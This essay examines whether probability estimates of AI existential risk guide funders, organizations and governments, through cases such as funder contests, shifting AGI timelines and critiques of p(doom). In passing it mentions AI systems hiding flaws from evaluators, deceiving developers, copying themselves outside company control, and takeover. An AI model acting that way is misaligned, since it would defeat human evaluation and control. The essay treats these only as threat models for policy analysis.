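Evidence could narrow the uncertainty in most of the three-grant model's inputs, some more than others. *T* is the easiest to narrow, because researchers can measure AI progress every few months and the remaining time keeps shrinking. Governments could estimate *g* by giving evaluators models with known hidden flaws and counting how many of those models they stop, although a superintelligent system might hide its flaws better. Researchers could study *r* by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

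Evidence about *r* could also make safety rules cheaper. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a regulator guarantees limits on both the monthly hazard and the delay. In this scenario, stronger evidence that safety research works would cut the cost of the guarantee from 13% to 4.1% of the value customers receive over five years.

The effect of a dollar is harder to estimate. Nobody can rerun the world with and without a grant, and *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists randomized trials as impossible. Funders can check whether past campaigns changed laws and whether companies adopted methods from past research, but there are few such cases, and none involved a ten-year halt.

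Experiments cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call this a subjective question and leave it to policymakers. Whether to gamble is also a matter of judgment. Funding a 5% chance of a halt removes 1.9 percentage points of risk on average, but there is a 95% chance that the money achieves nothing. A funder may reasonably prefer governance work that is more likely to help, even if it helps only a little.

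The weight given to future generations can also change the ranking. The three-grant model measures humanity's chance of survival, so it doesn't count deaths from aging during a halt. If the goal is instead for people alive today to live to see a safe launch, and they die at the constant 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model, the advocacy grant's 5% chance of a halt is worth 0.8 points instead of 1.9, and research leads with 1.2. But that death rate is probably too high for the next few years (see Section 5). At 1% a year, advocacy is narrowly ahead again, by 1.4 points to 1.3. Two people who both count only those alive today could therefore disagree about which grant to make, and better mortality figures might settle the disagreement.

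## Do the numbers guide organizations, and do they help or distort?

A funder could choose grants the way Section 9 does, by estimating a few inputs and comparing them with break-even values. It is hard to tell whether any organization does this, because a number in a strategy document may have shaped the strategy or may have been added later to defend it. Good evidence of influence would be a decision that changed soon after an estimate did, with an explanation from the person who made the decision.

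### Two contests to change a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity that depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its probability estimates about AI. It estimated a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because it lost control of AGI, if someone developed AGI by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It wrote that learning it was wrong would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)."

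The probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund. He described them as fair betting odds and said they did not come from detailed models backed by strong evidence. He thought Carlsmith's estimates for the separate premises were reasonable but the total was perhaps somewhat low.

A total like this can help a funder choose between AI and other causes. Suppose each AI grant removes a fixed share of the risk. Cutting the estimate from 15% to 7% would then roughly halve the value of every AI grant. The fund should move money to other causes only if its AI grants had been less than about twice as good as the alternatives. The ranking of the AI grants would stay the same (Section 9), so the contest could have helped the fund decide how much to spend on AI, but not which AI grants to make.

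Nobody found out whether the fund would have moved any money. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on almost the same questions. It offered $225,000 for six essays that influenced its views on when AGI would arrive and how likely a catastrophic loss of control would then be (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023). The winners argued, among other things, that AI systems are unlikely to deceive their developers by default and that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Froolow's survey analysis won $25,000. Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament in Section 4, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

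In the comments on Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a reader asked how much the funder had changed its mind. Schukraft answered that the staff held a range of opinions and that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views "a ton." He was not surprised that the winners were more skeptical than the judges, because the contest was meant to find the best challenges.

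The judges may have had good reasons for keeping their views. But they had rewarded some essays for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected, and they didn't say which arguments had persuaded them. Mowshowitz complained that readers could therefore do little with the results. Another commenter feared that people would defer to the winning essays anyway because a prestigious funder had picked them. The contest and the $6.3 million in grants Open Philanthropy had already recommended for the institute's research are evidence that it wanted criticism of its estimates, but the contest doesn't show that a new estimate changed any grant to an AI safety organization.

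### Advice that followed a new estimate

METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic had a more visible effect. Eight days later, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. It argued that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months.

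Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are doing work that won't produce results that soon. He wants them to press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or to lobby California for a law or an executive order. If an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurred, they could also lobby Congress and the White House. He wants technical researchers outside the companies to investigate incidents and to measure AI progress and compute use, because a pause would require those measurements. He thinks some people should still work on alignment in case superintelligence does arrive soon.

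In this case, the estimate clearly came before the advice. In December 2024, Jurkovic expected AGI around the end of 2027. A February 2026 edit to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024) moved the date to the end of 2029 because his predictions for 2025 had been slightly too bullish. Another edit in November 2026 moved it back to the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report.

The number of years left matters more to this advice than it did to the three grants in Section 9, which all took effect at once. A campaign that needs three years to change the law achieves nothing if the danger arrives in 14 months. But it is hard to plan around a forecast date that moves by two years and back again within nine months. Someone who trusted the February date could have started a three-year project that looked nearly worthless by November. Other forecasters also changed their views. 80,000 Hours'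 *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how its host recorded a video on why many experts expected AGI later than before, but opinion shifted again before the video came out.

At least one reader acted on Jurkovic's post. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) reports being surprised to learn from the post that only about 15 people worked full-time on AI safety legislation in California. Moses, who was already somewhat involved in state politics, began to look for a way to help. A headcount like this is a better guide to the marginal value of one more person than a p(doom) is.

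Moses then found a problem with the advice. California bills usually take effect the following January, so a law that must work within 6 to 12 months needs a two-thirds vote, a place in the budget, or emergency powers. An executive order would be faster.

Another campaign in the state has a more exact target of 23,552 calls. Ben AI Safety (2026), in *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence*, takes this number from an online model of messaging campaigns and says it would most likely be enough to pass a law in a state of about 40 million people. The schedule calls for 203 calls by January 1 and 2,788 by March 1. Nobody knows so precisely how many calls it takes to pass a law, but the precision probably does little harm, since volunteers would have the same work to do this month if the target were 20,000 or 30,000. It would do harm if the organizers stopped at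 23,552 or gave up because they expected to fall short.

These cases show that the numbers influenced individuals. It is harder to tell whether they influenced the organizations in the 2026 dispute. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts after METR's report, but it had already recommended an international slowdown in July. Amodei called for pacing in September, before the report, and cited the recent acceleration of AI progress as one reason. If that acceleration did change his mind, a measurement of the speed of AI progress influenced him more than any estimate of existential risk.

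### Arguments that need no estimate

Carlsmith's 2021 report estimated the existential risk from AI and left policy aside. His March 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, addresses policy, and its introduction reaches its main conclusions without citing a probability. Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, so if humanity might realistically run out of time, it should be able to slow down. He favors significant effort toward the ability to restrain AI, is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about treaties, and rejects the idea that the field should abandon technical work.

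Carlsmith imagines two rival countries and supposes that the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, your country should rush too, because winning is safer and your country prefers it. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much your country values a world led by its rival. Suppose it values a world under its own leadership at 1 and extinction at 0, and that the outcome if neither country rushes lies halfway between the two countries' preferred worlds. If a world under the rival is worth more than about 0.11, your country does better to hold back when the rival holds back. Economists call this kind of game a stag hunt. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

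Carlsmith uses the figures to show how a race could work, and slightly different figures would make the same point. Estimates of whether a halt is feasible could change his conclusions instead. He warns, for instance, that better algorithms make any chips outside an agreement more dangerous, so how long a halt lasts depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but writes that he speaks only for himself.

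In its March 2025 policy recommendations to the White House science office, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as the only official AGI forecast from an AI company that its author knows of, and is skeptical of the date. It is hard to tell whether the forecast produced Anthropic's recommendations or only made them sound urgent.

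### What critics can check

A risk estimate is hard to critique without the assumptions behind it. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) wrote in *Time* that he believed there was about a 50% chance that everyone would die because of smarter-than-human AI. A reader who puts the risk at 5% can tell from this figure that an expert is far more worried, but not which assumption they disagree on.

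Readers can use a published model to answer that question. The comparison in Section 4 showed that Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ mostly on whether people could contain a dangerous system. Publishing a model also lets other people find mistakes in it. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's calculation and found a wrong entry in the table, and a mistake in Houlden's code turned out to have made pauses look worse than they were. Similar mistakes could have gone unnoticed in a prose argument for or against pausing.

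Published forecasts also let readers see when forecasters change their minds. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for one milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group explained why. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November, the group had to admit that even its most aggressive forecast had been too slow, and readers could see the size of the error.

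*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) gives accountability as a main reason for using probabilities. If forecasters give numbers, people can track who is usually right about AI progress. Hickman discloses working for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The argument holds for forecasts that can be checked soon, but it is weaker for extinction by 2100, because the forecasting tournament found no link between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

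### Why the oil platforms were easier

Martin and colleagues, who built the computer version of Carlsmith's argument, hope that models can also produce agreement. They cite the dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara (Section 2), where a model helped 20 of 22 organizations agree on one plan, which the California legislature then passed almost unanimously. Martin and colleagues say they saw this first-hand. One of them works for the company that makes the modeling software, so they aren't neutral judges of how much the model contributed to the agreement.

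The platforms were much easier to analyze than AI risk. Engineers could estimate the cost of removing them, biologists could study the fish living around them, and states on the Gulf of Mexico had already turned many platforms into artificial reefs. Nobody has comparable evidence about how fast alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence.

The plan also benefited most of the parties. Leaving the lower part of a platform in the sea costs much less than removing all of it, and the law gives the state a share of the savings. A long halt to AI development would produce no obvious savings to share. The companies would lose their main line of business, and some people would die of diseases that AI might have cured.

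Finally, one legislature could set rules for everyone, and it could decide about each platform separately and learn as it went. No institution has that authority over both American and Chinese AI developers, and after an AI takeover there may be no chance to decide again.

Some parts of the AI dispute look more like the platforms. A shared model is more likely to produce agreement on how long a waiting period should last than on whether to build superintelligence at all. The length of the wait is a narrow question that one government could settle for the companies under its control. Amodei and Lifland both want some delay, and the companies have records of how much each new model speeds up their research.

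### Are the estimates good enough for governments?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on any existing estimate of existential risk from AI. They reason that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and "an expert said 10%" isn't a reason a skeptic has to accept. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify the number.

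One way to estimate a risk is from past experience, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have tried this for AI, using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and fatal accidents, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Probability estimates can also be based on theory. Astronomers have never observed a civilization-ending asteroid impact, but they can estimate the chance of one because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. Technological progress and politics don't follow a law like this.

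The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that these two points differ by a factor of 100 or more.

Track records can't show which of these people to trust. A forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event would be better than one who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. But Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in the two forecasters' logarithmic scores. Their calculation assumes that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that 100,000 questions would be enough, but the tournament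 had only 172.

This thought experiment, which concerns very small risks, shows why a government can't tell from a forecaster's good record whether the risk is 1% or one in a million. It could more easily use scores to identify a forecaster who habitually said 30% when the truth was 1%, but only on ordinary questions, and skill at those may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. By their standard, a funder can use a 15% estimate to decide how to divide its own money. But Anthropic, in its submission to the White House, and MIRI, in its treaty proposal, both ask governments to act.

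The usual reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk, because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a safety rule would cost each person $850 and remove a tenth of the risk from AI. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, the rule is worthwhile if that risk is above

850 / (0.1 × 10,000,000) = 0.085%.

A government that rejects a rule because of its cost is acting as if the risk were too low to justify it, whether or not it names a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also make such judgments. They suspect that some restrictions on AI would increase existential risk, which means judging one risk to be larger than another. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view of it as a potentially superintelligent entity.

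The reply doesn't fully answer them, because they mainly demand justification, and most people make implicit judgments that they couldn't defend to a skeptic. The break-even figure helps here too, since a minister who can't defend a 10% risk may still be able to defend the claim that the risk is above 0.085%. The minister would also have to defend the claim that the rule removes a tenth of the risk, and evidence for that is as scarce as evidence for the total risk.

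### Anchors and exact figures

Published estimates may influence later ones, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people and then asked what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tournament's medians to have a similar effect. The risk is greater in contests that reward people for predicting each other's answers, as that tournament did, because submitting a well-known median then makes sense.

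The main studies of AI risk report no experiment on how much published p(doom)s anchor forecasters, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had seen his 40% estimate for disempowerment but still answered 5%. His list of steps may have had more influence than his estimate, since the reviewers, the superforecasters and Froolow's respondents all worked from versions of it. Funders who want independent estimates could ask some people to break down the problem themselves before reading anyone else's model.

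The evidence on the effect of precision is better. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering information, than those who received verbal ones such as "likely." This contradicts the common worry that numbers make decision-makers reckless. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate participants. If these results carry over to AI, numerical forecasts may help the funders who read them but make the forecasters overconfident.

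### What gets left out, and by whom

Carlsmith lists several ways that holding AI back could do harm: an international regime might concentrate power, authoritarian states might gain ground, a clumsy campaign might provoke a backlash, and unused progress might build up and arrive all at once. Nobody has good estimates for any of these, so modelers are likely to leave them out, which has the same effect as setting them to zero.

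In Section 8's example, a treaty campaign lowered the expected risk by 0.8 points, but the chance of a partisan backlash raised it by 0.3. Leaving out the backlash would overstate the campaign's net benefit by 60%. A defender of models can fairly answer that the formula has a term for backlash, so a critic can see that it is empty, while a prose argument can leave out a danger with no visible sign of the omission. But only people who read the formula can see the empty term, and most people see only the result.

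The choice of what to count may also reflect the modeler's interests. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have too many ties to AI companies and are too willing to let AI systems take charge of the future. Several people who produced influential estimates have such ties. Carlsmith left the field's largest funder for Anthropic. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* that Jurkovic works for METR, so his advice relies on his own employer's report.

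Interests can push estimates in either direction. An AI company gains if people think its products are safe, but Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is higher than those of most superforecasters. Organizations that raise money to prevent an AI catastrophe gain if donors think one is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community.

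Outsiders can rerun a public model with other inputs, as Gould and Bostock did with the AI Futures Project's. This helps guard against inputs that suit a preferred conclusion, but it is less effective when the model's question favors that conclusion. Bostrom's timing model, for example, calculates how long people alive today can expect to live, whatever inputs are used. Rerunning a model also fails as a check where the evidence is secret, as most of the evidence behind METR's estimate is.

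### Deciding without a single estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described one alternative in 2014. In what he calls sequence thinking, a person combines all their beliefs in one chain of reasoning and acts on the conclusion. In cluster thinking, they consider the decision from several perspectives, draw a conclusion from each, and limit how much any uncertain perspective can count.

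Suppose a funder has 10% confidence in a model that rates one grant 1,000 times as valuable as the alternatives. Sequence thinking, which relies on a single expected-value calculation, makes the grant worth at least 100 times as much as the alternatives, and this outweighs every other consideration. Cluster thinking gives the model only about a tenth of the weight in the decision, so the funder might reject the grant if the applicant's record, the views of other experts and common sense all count against it. This protects against a mistake in one model, but it could also lead a funder to reject a correct argument about an unprecedented danger. Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions and values sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas.

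His later writing on AI applies a similar attitude. Karnofsky prefers a "playbook" to a plan, meaning a set of measures that each help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well. His list consists of alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. People can try them all, do more of what works, and choose among them largely by what they are good at. (He discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic, which bears on the third item.)

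The playbook still depends on a view about how the problem is structured. If humanity has four independent routes to survival, each with a 10% chance, raising one to 20% raises the total chance from 34% to 42%. If survival needs four independent things to go right, each with a 10% chance, the same improvement raises the total from 0.01% to 0.02%. Karnofsky thinks humanity has a fair chance even without much more effort, so separate improvements look worthwhile to him. People who think humanity will almost certainly fail by default have reason to want a plan that achieves several things together.

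Robust decision-making is a method for finding a choice that does acceptably well under many assumptions. Analysts developed it for problems such as water supply in a changing climate. Mowshowitz applies the idea informally to AI timelines. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than would remain if superintelligence arrived in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence arrives later.

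The three grants in Section 9 illustrate the method. The table shows how many percentage points of risk reduction a funder would miss by making each choice instead of the best one. The mix puts 40% of the money into research, 35% into advocacy and 25% into governance. Its figures are based on the assumption that a partly funded grant achieves a proportional share of its effect.

| Assumptions | All research | All advocacy | All governance | Mix |
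|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.2, 1% chance of a halt | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| *r* = 0.02, 1% chance of a halt | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *r* = 0.2, 5% chance of a halt | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Largest loss | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The mix is never the best choice, but its largest loss is smaller than that of any other option. The funder doesn't need a probability for each row, but someone still has to decide which rows belong in the table, and adding a far-fetched one could change the answer.

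People with different estimates sometimes agree on what to do. In the interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought that either figure justified a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty.

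A risk threshold is a level of risk that a regulator forbids any company to exceed, whatever the expected benefits of its product, so the decision no longer depends on expected value. This would rule out gambles like the ones in Bostrom's model, but someone still has to estimate whether a system is below the limit. Many proposals therefore use capabilities instead. Karnofsky sketches a standard under which a company could not deploy a system that seemed able to copy itself and survive outside the company's control unless there was strong evidence that it was aligned and secure. Testers can check for a capability more easily than they can estimate a probability, although choosing which capabilities count still requires a judgment about risk.

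Carlsmith would make AI companies show that their systems are safe, as the builders of nuclear plants and airliners must. He thinks it should be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party has certified that the system meets clear safety standards. If nobody could estimate the risk well enough to certify a system, the company would have to wait.
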